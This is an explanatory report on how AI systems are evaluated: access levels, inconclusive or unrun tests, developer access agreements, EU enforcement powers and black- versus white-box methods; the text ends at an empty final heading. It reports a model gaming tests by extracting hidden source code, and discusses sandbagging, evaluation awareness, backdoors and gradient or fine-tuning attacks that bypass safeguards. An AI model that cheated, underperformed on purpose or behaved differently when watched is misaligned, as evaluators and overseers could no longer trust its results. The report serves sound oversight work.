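# Inconclusive results and access limits in evaluations of AI systems

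## Tests, access and the reasons a test may not run

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured attempt to find out what the system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators often cannot complete every test they plan. For example, an evaluator might plan forty tests of a language model that its developer sells through an interface, where customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Thirty-two of the tests need only this access. The other eight need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine the model's responses, and the developer does not share them. Without some further arrangement, the evaluator will get at most thirty-two results and will have to decide how to report the other eight tests.

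### Who tests AI systems, and what for

The forty tests make up an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tests that an evaluator runs on one system and reports together. Evaluators choose the tests based on the risks that worry them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the areas the institute covered in its first year: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on individuals and society, the ability to act autonomously over many steps, and the strength of safeguards.

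Developers test their own models and use the results directly in their decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside testers can check the work at both stages.

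Government institutes test models so that officials know what to expect, and developers may fix safeguards that the institutes break. Non-profits do similar work. METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. It has done most of them with developers, but it tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement.

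Many other people rely on the results without running tests themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list users, insurers, investors and policymakers. They also observe that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, so the evaluator with forty tests and an ordinary customer's interface is in a common position.

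### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for an evaluator's access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues took three of the terms from software testing and security and added "outside-the-box" themselves. They argue that black-box access, which outside auditors of the leading models had mostly worked with, is too limited for rigorous audits. Later proposals for what testers should receive still build on these categories.

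With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to send a model several hundred dangerous requests and count how many it answers.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), or some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Restricted fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, also counts as grey-box access. Token probabilities let an evaluator measure the chance of a rare answer with one query. Without them, if a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks the question a hundred times has about a 13% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98 to the power of 100).

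White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each number in the model or its input would affect the output. An evaluator can use gradients to search for an input that bypasses the model's refusals, instead of guessing.

Outside-the-box access gives an evaluator information about the system through its training data, documentation, the developer's internal test results and staff. An evaluator who has the training data can search it for the test questions to find out whether a high score might come from memory. Some evaluations have little to do with a model's replies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR examined non-public evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public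 information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Researchers define these categories differently, so a reader can't learn much from the label alone about what access an evaluator had. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning beyond ordinary grey-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for evaluators who can also rewrite the training objective. They count as black-box some access that ordinary customers don't get, such as the model's raw reasoning or a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The deepest access that the Future of Life Institute (2025) found for any outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-5 was a helpful-only or base model without filters,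 which is still black-box by that definition. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that runs somebody else's model and has the logs and prompts but can't see any of the internals.

### The model and the deployed system

In the strict sense, a model is its weights. Customers always use a deployed system, which is the weights plus everything the developer puts around them, including filters that screen requests and replies, standing instructions, tools such as web search, and the software that serves the answers. Evaluators often add a layer of their own. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a model work through a task, and treats the harness as part of what the evaluator has tested.

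According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share would presumably be much higher in a safety suite, which concentrates on sensitive topics. If an evaluator sends Fable 5 questions about cyberattacks and records refusals, those refusals may well have come from Opus 4.8.

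An evaluator with black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the model, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a refusal. If a filter did, the test result applies to the product but doesn't show what the model would produce if someone stole the weights or found a way around the filter.

Developers can and do test the layers of a system separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results) includes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production. Those results describe the model better than the product. OpenAI generally uses its safety results for GPT-5.5 to cover GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model running with more computation in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risk. This policy is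 reasonable, but readers must rely on OpenAI's judgement about when the setting matters.

### Why a planned test gives no answer

Suppose the evaluator with forty tests has clear answers from twenty-seven of them when the testing period ends. The other thirteen gave no clear answer, for different reasons.

The developer refused access for five of the tests. In these, the evaluator would retrain the model on a small set of harmful examples to see whether dangerous knowledge that safety training had suppressed comes back. The developer offers no fine-tuning service for this model, so the evaluator asked for the weights, and the developer said no. A refusal can also cover an entire model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the AI Security Institute test that model before its release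 in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out. Government testers had earlier received much more, including systems at several stages of development and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

For three more tests, the evaluator never requested access because it assumed the developer would refuse. These tests would examine the model's activations for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. In a results table, this gap looks the same as a refusal, although the evaluator made the decision rather than the developer.

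Two tests could not be run because there was too little time and too few queries. Asking a model 500 questions 20 times each takes 10,000 queries. If the developer allows 1,000 a day, that test takes ten days, not counting the time needed to read the answers. Charnock and colleagues point out that such limits can keep results from reaching statistical significance. They also report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists eight days for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5. In the most thorough testing that the AI Security Institute describes, domain experts attack the model by hand, which can take several weeks, so a short window rules it out.

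One test broke because a file was missing from the model's working environment, and the evaluator noticed on the last day. Such failures are easy to misread. An automatic scorer that finds no correct answer may record that the model lacks the ability, even though nobody could have completed the task. OpenAI considers broken problems common enough to check for them routinely.

The last two tests finished but were inconclusive. One gave a result too uncertain to use because the range of plausible values was consistent with both a harmless model and a dangerous one. METR (2026) encountered an extreme case when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model had cheated on many tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR discarded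 those attempts, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks. It estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The other test gave a result that the evaluator could not trust. A number may look precise and still fail to measure what the test was for. METR tried alternatives to discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. When it counted them all as failures, which is its standard method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. The result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

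Besides cheating, a result may be unreliable because the model saw the questions in training, refused a task it could have done, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even a good result is harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its abilities. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. The test therefore doesn't establish how the model would behave without that suspicion.

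The evaluator recorded the eleven tests that produced no evidence as "not run" and the two that ran without settling their question as "inconclusive".

### "No problem found" and "not examined"

Suppose all twenty-seven clear answers are reassuring. The evaluator publishes a summary table with one line for each risk. The line for biological weapons draws on nine of the forty tests. In four of them, the evaluator simply asks for dangerous help. The other five are the retraining tests for which the developer refused access.

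| Question | Tests planned | Tests that ran | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous help when a user asks for it? | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Does it give such help after retraining on harmful examples? | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows zero problems because the evaluator ran four tests and found none, while the second row shows zero because its tests never took place. When the column is added up, the summary line becomes "Biological weapons: no problem found". That line is accurate, but a company deciding whether to let its customers fine-tune the model could take it as clearance, even though nobody examined that question.

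Even careful documents can leave readers with the wrong idea of what an external test covered. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, using five tasks, to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that its summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment, which is roughly whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. The work was also not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the opening summary of its system card, Anthropic gives its own conclusion about AI research and adds that "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." In the next sentence, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic does not claim that METR checked this second judgement, but someone reading quickly could easily assume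 it did.

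## Finding out what access each test needs, and obtaining it

The evaluator with forty tests learned nothing from eight of them because it lacked the necessary access. It could have discovered this before testing began, while there was still time to negotiate or choose different tests. To find such gaps early, an evaluator writes down for each test the claim that the result should support, the least access that can support it, the access offered, and what to do if that is not enough.

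### Starting from the claim

Tests that sound alike can need very different access. "The model doesn't help with biological weapons" may mean that the product refuses ordinary users, which an evaluator can check through a customer's interface. If it means that the model lacks the knowledge, the evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse. If it means that nobody could bring the knowledge out by retraining the model, the evaluator needs to be able to fine-tune it.

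In a November 2026 agreement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI and Apollo Research started from the claims to be assessed. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. The agreement breaks this into four claims: training did not reward such subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo could work on the second claim largely by querying models. It needs training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training for the first claim, and evidence of what the models did inside the company for the third.

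It helps to ask for the least access the test needs. A developer's security team can judge a request for the activations from one layer on 2,000 named prompts more easily than a request for "white-box access".

Suppose a second evaluator has eight tests to run and ten business days with a model before its release. The developer lets the evaluator query the model, read its raw reasoning, and switch the filters on and off. It also supplies a written description of the training data. It doesn't offer token probabilities, fine-tuning or activations.

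| Test | Claim it should support | Least access | What follows from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The product refuses most requests for dangerous help | Queries to the deployed system | Run |
| Filter strength | The filters stop at least 95% of dangerous requests | Filters that the evaluator can switch on and off | Run each request twice |
| Reasoning traces | The model's written reasoning shows no plan to deceive | Raw reasoning | Run |
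| Dangerous capability without safeguards | The model lacks the knowledge to give substantial help | Helpful-only version, filters off | Run with filters off and narrow the claim |
| Rare answers | The model picks the dangerous option less than 0.1% of the time | Token probabilities | Sample many answers to fewer questions |
| Fine-tuned capability | Retraining does not bring out dangerous knowledge | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Ask; otherwise not run |
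| Internal probes | The model's activations show no sign that it recognises a test | Activations on chosen prompts | Ask, or have the developer run it |
| Training-data check | The test questions were not in the training data | A search of the training data | Ask, or have the developer search |

The first three tests can run as planned. For the filter test, the evaluator can send the same requests with the filters on and off and count how many the filters stop, which doesn't require seeing inside the system.

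The evaluator can also run the capability test, but the result will support a weaker claim. The model has still been trained to refuse some requests, so a useless answer could be a refusal rather than a sign that it lacks the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues point out that the raw reasoning can help to tell these apart. Without a helpful-only version, though, the evaluator should claim only that the model gave no substantial help with its filters off.

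For the rare-answer test, the evaluator can query the model repeatedly instead of using token probabilities. If 3,000 answers to a question don't include the dangerous one, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model gives that answer less than about 0.1% of the time. This is practical for a handful of questions but not for hundreds.

The last three tests require the developer to agree to more access. The evaluator should ask for it in writing, even if it expects a refusal, so that the reason for any gap is on record. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can accept one of the substitutes described below, look for a black-box test that bears on the same claim, or record the test as not run.

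### Model access, information and time

The second evaluator's offer provided fairly good access to the model but little time to test it. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate dimensions, which distinguishes a week of external testing without documentation from a month with full records. They wrote their taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it also works for most safety test suites.

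They divide information into four types: training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations, and safeguards. Each type has three levels of disclosure: minimal, substantial and comprehensive. For the developer's own evaluations, minimal disclosure consists only of assertions about what the developer found. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure adds full reports and transcripts. For training data, minimal disclosure is a list of excluded topics and sources, substantial disclosure gives the share of material with both harmless and dangerous uses, and comprehensive disclosure allows controlled searches of the datasets. The training-data check in the table therefore needs comprehensive disclosure, even though the test is simple.

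With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually only apply methods they already have. A longer period lets them design tests for the particular model, fix any that break and repeat those that gave unclear results. But the developer may keep changing the model during that time, and the version tested may end up too different from the one it releases.

More access on one dimension can sometimes make up for less on another. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how likely a model is to give a particular answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions, and the true probability is about 2%. To get a standard error of half a percentage point by sampling, the evaluator needs 784 answers per question (0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005²), or 392,000 in total. At 1,000 queries a day, that takes more than a year. With access to token probabilities, the evaluator would need only one query per question and could finish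 in half a day. The reduction in queries is smaller for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning, which the evaluator also has to sample.

But time and documents can't replace every kind of model access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, which would be very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator with the full training dataset.

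The authors combine the three dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Full activations and gradients, a custom training objective, direct access to filters |
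| Information | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Sampling settings, tool configurations, internal evaluation methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |
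| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code has three standards for what is appropriate, but it doesn't list what an evaluator should receive under each. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

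The mapping from levels to standards is Charnock and colleagues' own reading, and a developer could dispute parts of it. For example, when monitoring a model after release, signatories must let outside evaluators use the versions with the fewest safeguards and see the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. This inference seems sensible. They also warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" does not necessarily satisfy the code.

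Actual access is uneven when measured against these levels. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were half the AL1 minimum. But Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach", because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. Developers have also provided many parts of AL2 before, on different occasions. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses.

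An evaluator that requests access by level should still name each item it needs. Charnock and colleagues classify observing activations as grey-box access, and AL2 is their grey-box level, but they don't list activations among the items for AL2. An evaluator that negotiated "AL2 access" to run internal probes might find that it couldn't run them.

### Checking the connection before a run

Access that looks sufficient beforehand can fail once the tests start. *IB²*, also written IBIB (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), describes a protocol that checks for this automatically. It is designed for business tasks such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases, and its suite has 128 of them.

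Their main example involves one set of weights that different companies host. The model scored 26.12 out of 100 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave. The authors later found that DeepInfra accepted at most four images per request, while the suite required thirteen. CoreWeave advertised outputs of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. They ran the suite only once on each service, so the 36-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of these limits. But someone who saw only the model's name and the two scores couldn't tell that the limits existed.

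The protocol has ten conditions. The evaluator checks them with synthetic requests, before sending any real test question.

| Condition | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| 1. Route and settings | The expected provider and model respond, with automatic fallbacks off |
| 2. Context and output limit | The advertised context length matches the plan, and requests carry the planned output limit |
| 3. Structured output | The reply follows the required format |
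| 4. Images | Thirteen images arrive unchanged and the reply is valid |
| 5. Tool choice | Given 25 tools, the model calls the right one with the right inputs |
| 6. Tool results | The model receives a tool's result and completes its answer |
| 7. Long output | The model writes at least 32,769 tokens and stops by itself |
| 8. Reasoning record | The provider returns reasoning or a count of reasoning tokens |
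| 9. Usage and cost | Each response comes with token counts and a price |
| 10. Data retention | The settings require zero retention and forbid data collection |

Conditions 1 to 7 cover whether the service can do the work, and conditions 8 to 10 cover records and data handling. If all ten pass, the outcome is "bound", and the evaluator may run the suite. If the only failures affect documents supplied as images, the outcome is "partial coverage", and the evaluator reports that group as uncovered and runs the rest. In every other case the outcome is "withheld", and no test runs. A crashed request leaves some later conditions unobserved, and any unobserved condition also rules out "bound".

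If the evaluator finds an incompatibility at this stage, it never records a score of zero, because it hasn't measured anything yet. If the service passes this stage but cuts off an answer during the real run, that failure counts, since a customer would have experienced it too.

Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that "partial coverage" can't occur in the current version. The only image condition applies to both charts and image-only documents, so a service that fails it is always withheld. DeepInfra would have been withheld, although partial coverage was meant for failures limited to image-only documents. To avoid the same problem, a safety evaluator would need at least one separate check for each group of tests it might want to drop.

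A safety suite would also need some different conditions. The evaluator with eight tests should confirm that the filters switch off, that the reasoning it receives is raw rather than a summary, and that its daily quota covers the planned queries. For a product like Claude Fable 5, where another model writes some of the replies, the first condition in the table would already catch the substitution if the interface showed which model had answered. Checks like these rely heavily on what the provider reports, so they catch mistakes and undisclosed limits much better than deliberate deception.

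### What evaluators could get in late 2026

Some evaluators gained much deeper access during 2026. In May, METR reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. On October 15, Anthropic described three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

Evaluators in the first tier of access to Anthropic carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds access close to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own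 risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR was the only evaluator in this tier at the time, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Not knowing the architecture may rule out some tests of the model's internals, because someone designing a probe generally needs to know what the activations at each layer represent and how the layers connect.

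OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk with staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier pledged employee-level access, and thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of that. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which is new. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted such white-box access on closed models.

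Some evaluators are also getting more time. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which was separate from its employee-level access, used internal data supplied over about eleven weeks. Developers still grant all of this access voluntarily and choose the evaluators.

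### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to demand access to general-purpose models, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists running evaluations and issuing fines among the office's powers.

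The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) was still in draft in April 2026. The Commission adopted it on July 20, and it entered into force on August 10. Under Article 2, the access that the Commission requests may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so it will not always include the weights. The developer must make sure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the work.

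The Commission can also order a developer to turn off any logging that would record the tests. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) supported this power because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model's behaviour to them.

Uuk asked for two changes that the Commission did not clearly make: an evaluation period matched to the model's complexity and risk, and an explicit right to test versions without safeguards. The chapter on evaluations sets no minimum length. The Commission could probably obtain versions without safeguards by asking for whatever employees can use, though a developer might dispute this. Uuk also objected that experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest, but the final text requires them to.

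These powers help an independent evaluator only if the Commission appoints it. The Commission also seems to have begun with information requests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to requests sent in late August. Such requests can produce documents, but the Commission would still have to test a model to check the documents' claims about it.

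### Why developers limit access

Developers' security concerns have some basis. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or probe its filters learn how to get around its safeguards, and their notes would be useful to an attacker. A helpful-only model is itself dangerous if the wrong person can use it. Charnock and colleagues add that people who evaluate several developers' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

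Attackers target evaluators as well. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists automated alerts, reviews of who has access, and security tests and audits at least once a year among its defences. Charnock and colleagues argue that precautions from other industries would deal with most of the remaining risk. For example, an evaluator can have a temporary account and see only what its task requires.

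The tests can also cause harm. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models after cybersecurity evaluation incidents that it reported on July 30. It has since resumed this testing with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the secret is sometimes the evidence an evaluator needs. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said details were redacted from METR's study because they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up their own research. Good security doesn't resolve this objection, which concerns publication rather than theft. The objection is a stronger reason to limit what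 readers see than to keep the evidence from a trusted evaluator.

Customer data raises a different problem because customers have their own interest in privacy. But an evaluator can't fully study what a model does in real use without some record of that use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to have complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened. If an incident involved a customer, giving investigators this access could conflict with the kind of exclusion METR accepted at Anthropic.

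Finally, somebody at the developer has to set all this up and supervise it. A dedicated contact person and a common standard such as AEF-1 would reduce the work.

### Substitutes for handing over the model

Several arrangements let an evaluator run deeper tests while the developer keeps the weights, but each still requires the evaluator to accept something without verifying it.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to build an interface that lets the evaluator request activations or fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. This could cover both the retraining and the probe tests. But the evaluator can't confirm from the outside that the interface runs the same weights as the product, or that the values it returns are complete and unaltered.

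Secure facilities give evaluators more access. The evaluator works in the developer's building on the developer's machines, perhaps with an escort and a room for reading documents. It can explore and follow up on unexpected results, which suits tests whose questions aren't fixed in advance. But the developer still decides which systems and records the machines can reach, and it may be able to log everything the evaluator does. A second team also can't easily repeat the work.

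Alternatively, the developer can run the evaluator's test while the evaluator watches. For the probe test, the evaluator would supply the prompts and analysis code, and the developer would return a result. This reveals very little about the model, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer loaded the right version and can't see any earlier practice runs. If the result depends on elicitation, the evaluator also can't be sure that the developer tried hard enough.

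Stenstrom and colleagues compute a digital fingerprint of the whole test plan, including the tasks, the exact requests and the system's settings, and they allow additions to a run only if the fingerprint matches. If both sides agreed on a fingerprint in advance, neither could change the plan without the other noticing, though the fingerprint wouldn't prove which weights produced the answers.

In the weakest form of developer-run testing, the developer states the result and no outsider observes the test. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A developer could similarly assure an evaluator that a search of the training data found none of the evaluator's questions, but the evaluator would not know how thorough the search was or whether it would have caught paraphrased questions.

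Mutual privacy methods are meant to let an evaluator test a model without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing its test questions. One tool is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look inside and that runs code both have approved. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without disclosing the private data it used. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves have also required all parties to be online at the same time.

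Even a working enclave or proof covers only the computation that the two sides agreed on. It can show that a particular set of weights gave a particular score, but the evaluator still needs evidence that the product customers use runs on the same weights. If the score is surprising, the evaluator can't investigate why unless the two sides agree on another computation.

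## Choosing between black-box and white-box tests

When a developer refuses white-box access, the evaluator can often find a black-box test that is relevant to the same risk. Sometimes that test is just as good, and in several recent experiments black-box methods did better than white-box ones. But outputs alone can't support every claim an evaluator might make.

### What each kind of test measures

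A black-box test of a product measures the whole deployed system, while a white-box test measures only the weights, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. The black-box test shows more directly whether customers can get dangerous help.

Outputs may not show which part of the product refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guards, which are separate models that screen requests before the main model receives them. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal message and the main model never answers. The researchers ran the guards themselves and knew this message, so they could count the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. They put one guard in front of two openly available models, sent 100 harmful requests in each condition, and varied what the guard could read.

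| What the guard could read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

All three conditions would look the same in a results table that reported only refusals. The last one can't occur in a real deployment, because a real guard never receives the plain request, but Zhang and colleagues found that some published test code creates it without the evaluator noticing. They also compared two guards that looked about equally safe, with refusals in 100 and 91 of 100 responses. The first guard had blocked 99 requests itself, while all 91 refusals for the second came from the model behind it.

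The guard's share of the refusals shows what to retest when something changes. If the developer replaced the model behind the second guard with a less cautious one, most of the 91 refusals could disappear. The share doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. An evaluator can find the share without seeing the weights by asking the developer for the guard's refusal message or a record of which requests it blocked.

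### The case for white-box access

Casper and colleagues begin their argument for white-box access by noting that nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box evaluator has to guess which ones matter. The evaluator can confirm that a failure exists by finding it, but an evaluator who finds none has learned little about the inputs they didn't try.

White-box access allows a stronger search because an attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards the forbidden answer. This works best on images, where pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Researchers use approximations for text because words can't change that gradually. Many black-box attacks also rely on white-box ones. The attacker uses gradients to find a prompt that works on an open model and then tries it on the closed one.

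An evaluator with white-box access can also change a model's activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that makes the model fail. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes some failures, such as backdoors, easier to find, and that a model that still behaves well under these changes deserves more confidence. But the altered activations may not correspond to any real input, so a failure they cause might never occur in use.

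Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, but they think black-box and white-box methods find different failures. Black-box searches often produce ordinary sentences, whereas white-box searches that use gradients often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

The second reason given for white-box testing is that fine-tuning can undo safety training. Researchers have done this with a small number of harmful examples, so an evaluator needs to retrain the model to find out what harmful behavior somebody else could restore. This matters most if the developer publishes the weights or sells a fine-tuning service. Otherwise, the test still shows what could happen if the weights were stolen, but its importance depends on how likely theft is.

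The third reason is that an evaluator can inspect the model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, the evaluator can only collect examples in which the answers don't differ. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for adjusting its answers.

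In practice, this test would rarely give such a clear result. A capable model almost certainly represents something as obvious as a user's stated politics, whether or not it panders to the user. If a probe found nothing, the evaluator would still have to rule out that the probe was too weak. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

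### Behaviours with rare triggers

In the rare-answer test described earlier, the evaluator knew which question to ask and only had to repeat it. Finding a behaviour is much harder when the evaluator doesn't know which input triggers it.

Suppose a model behaves badly on one in a million of the prompts that users send. An evaluator who tests 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour (1 − 0.999999^10,000). A 95% chance would require about three million prompts, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If the product handles 50 million prompts a day, its users would encounter the behaviour about 50 times a day.

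*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the general version of this problem. If an evaluator takes *n* samples and the true probability is far below 1/*n*, the observed rate will almost always be zero, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller. Token probabilities alone don't solve this, because they only show how likely an answer is for a prompt the evaluator has already chosen. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary users never write, no sample of ordinary prompts will contain it.

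Evaluators can improve on random sampling by writing prompts about the subjects that worry them or by using gradients to search for a trigger. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A gradient search may find a string that no user would type. To estimate a rate, evaluators can use importance sampling, which means drawing more of the inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour and giving each of them less weight. Evaluators should therefore decide before testing whether they want to claim that a failure exists or that it happens at a certain rate.

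### Claims that behavioural tests can't verify

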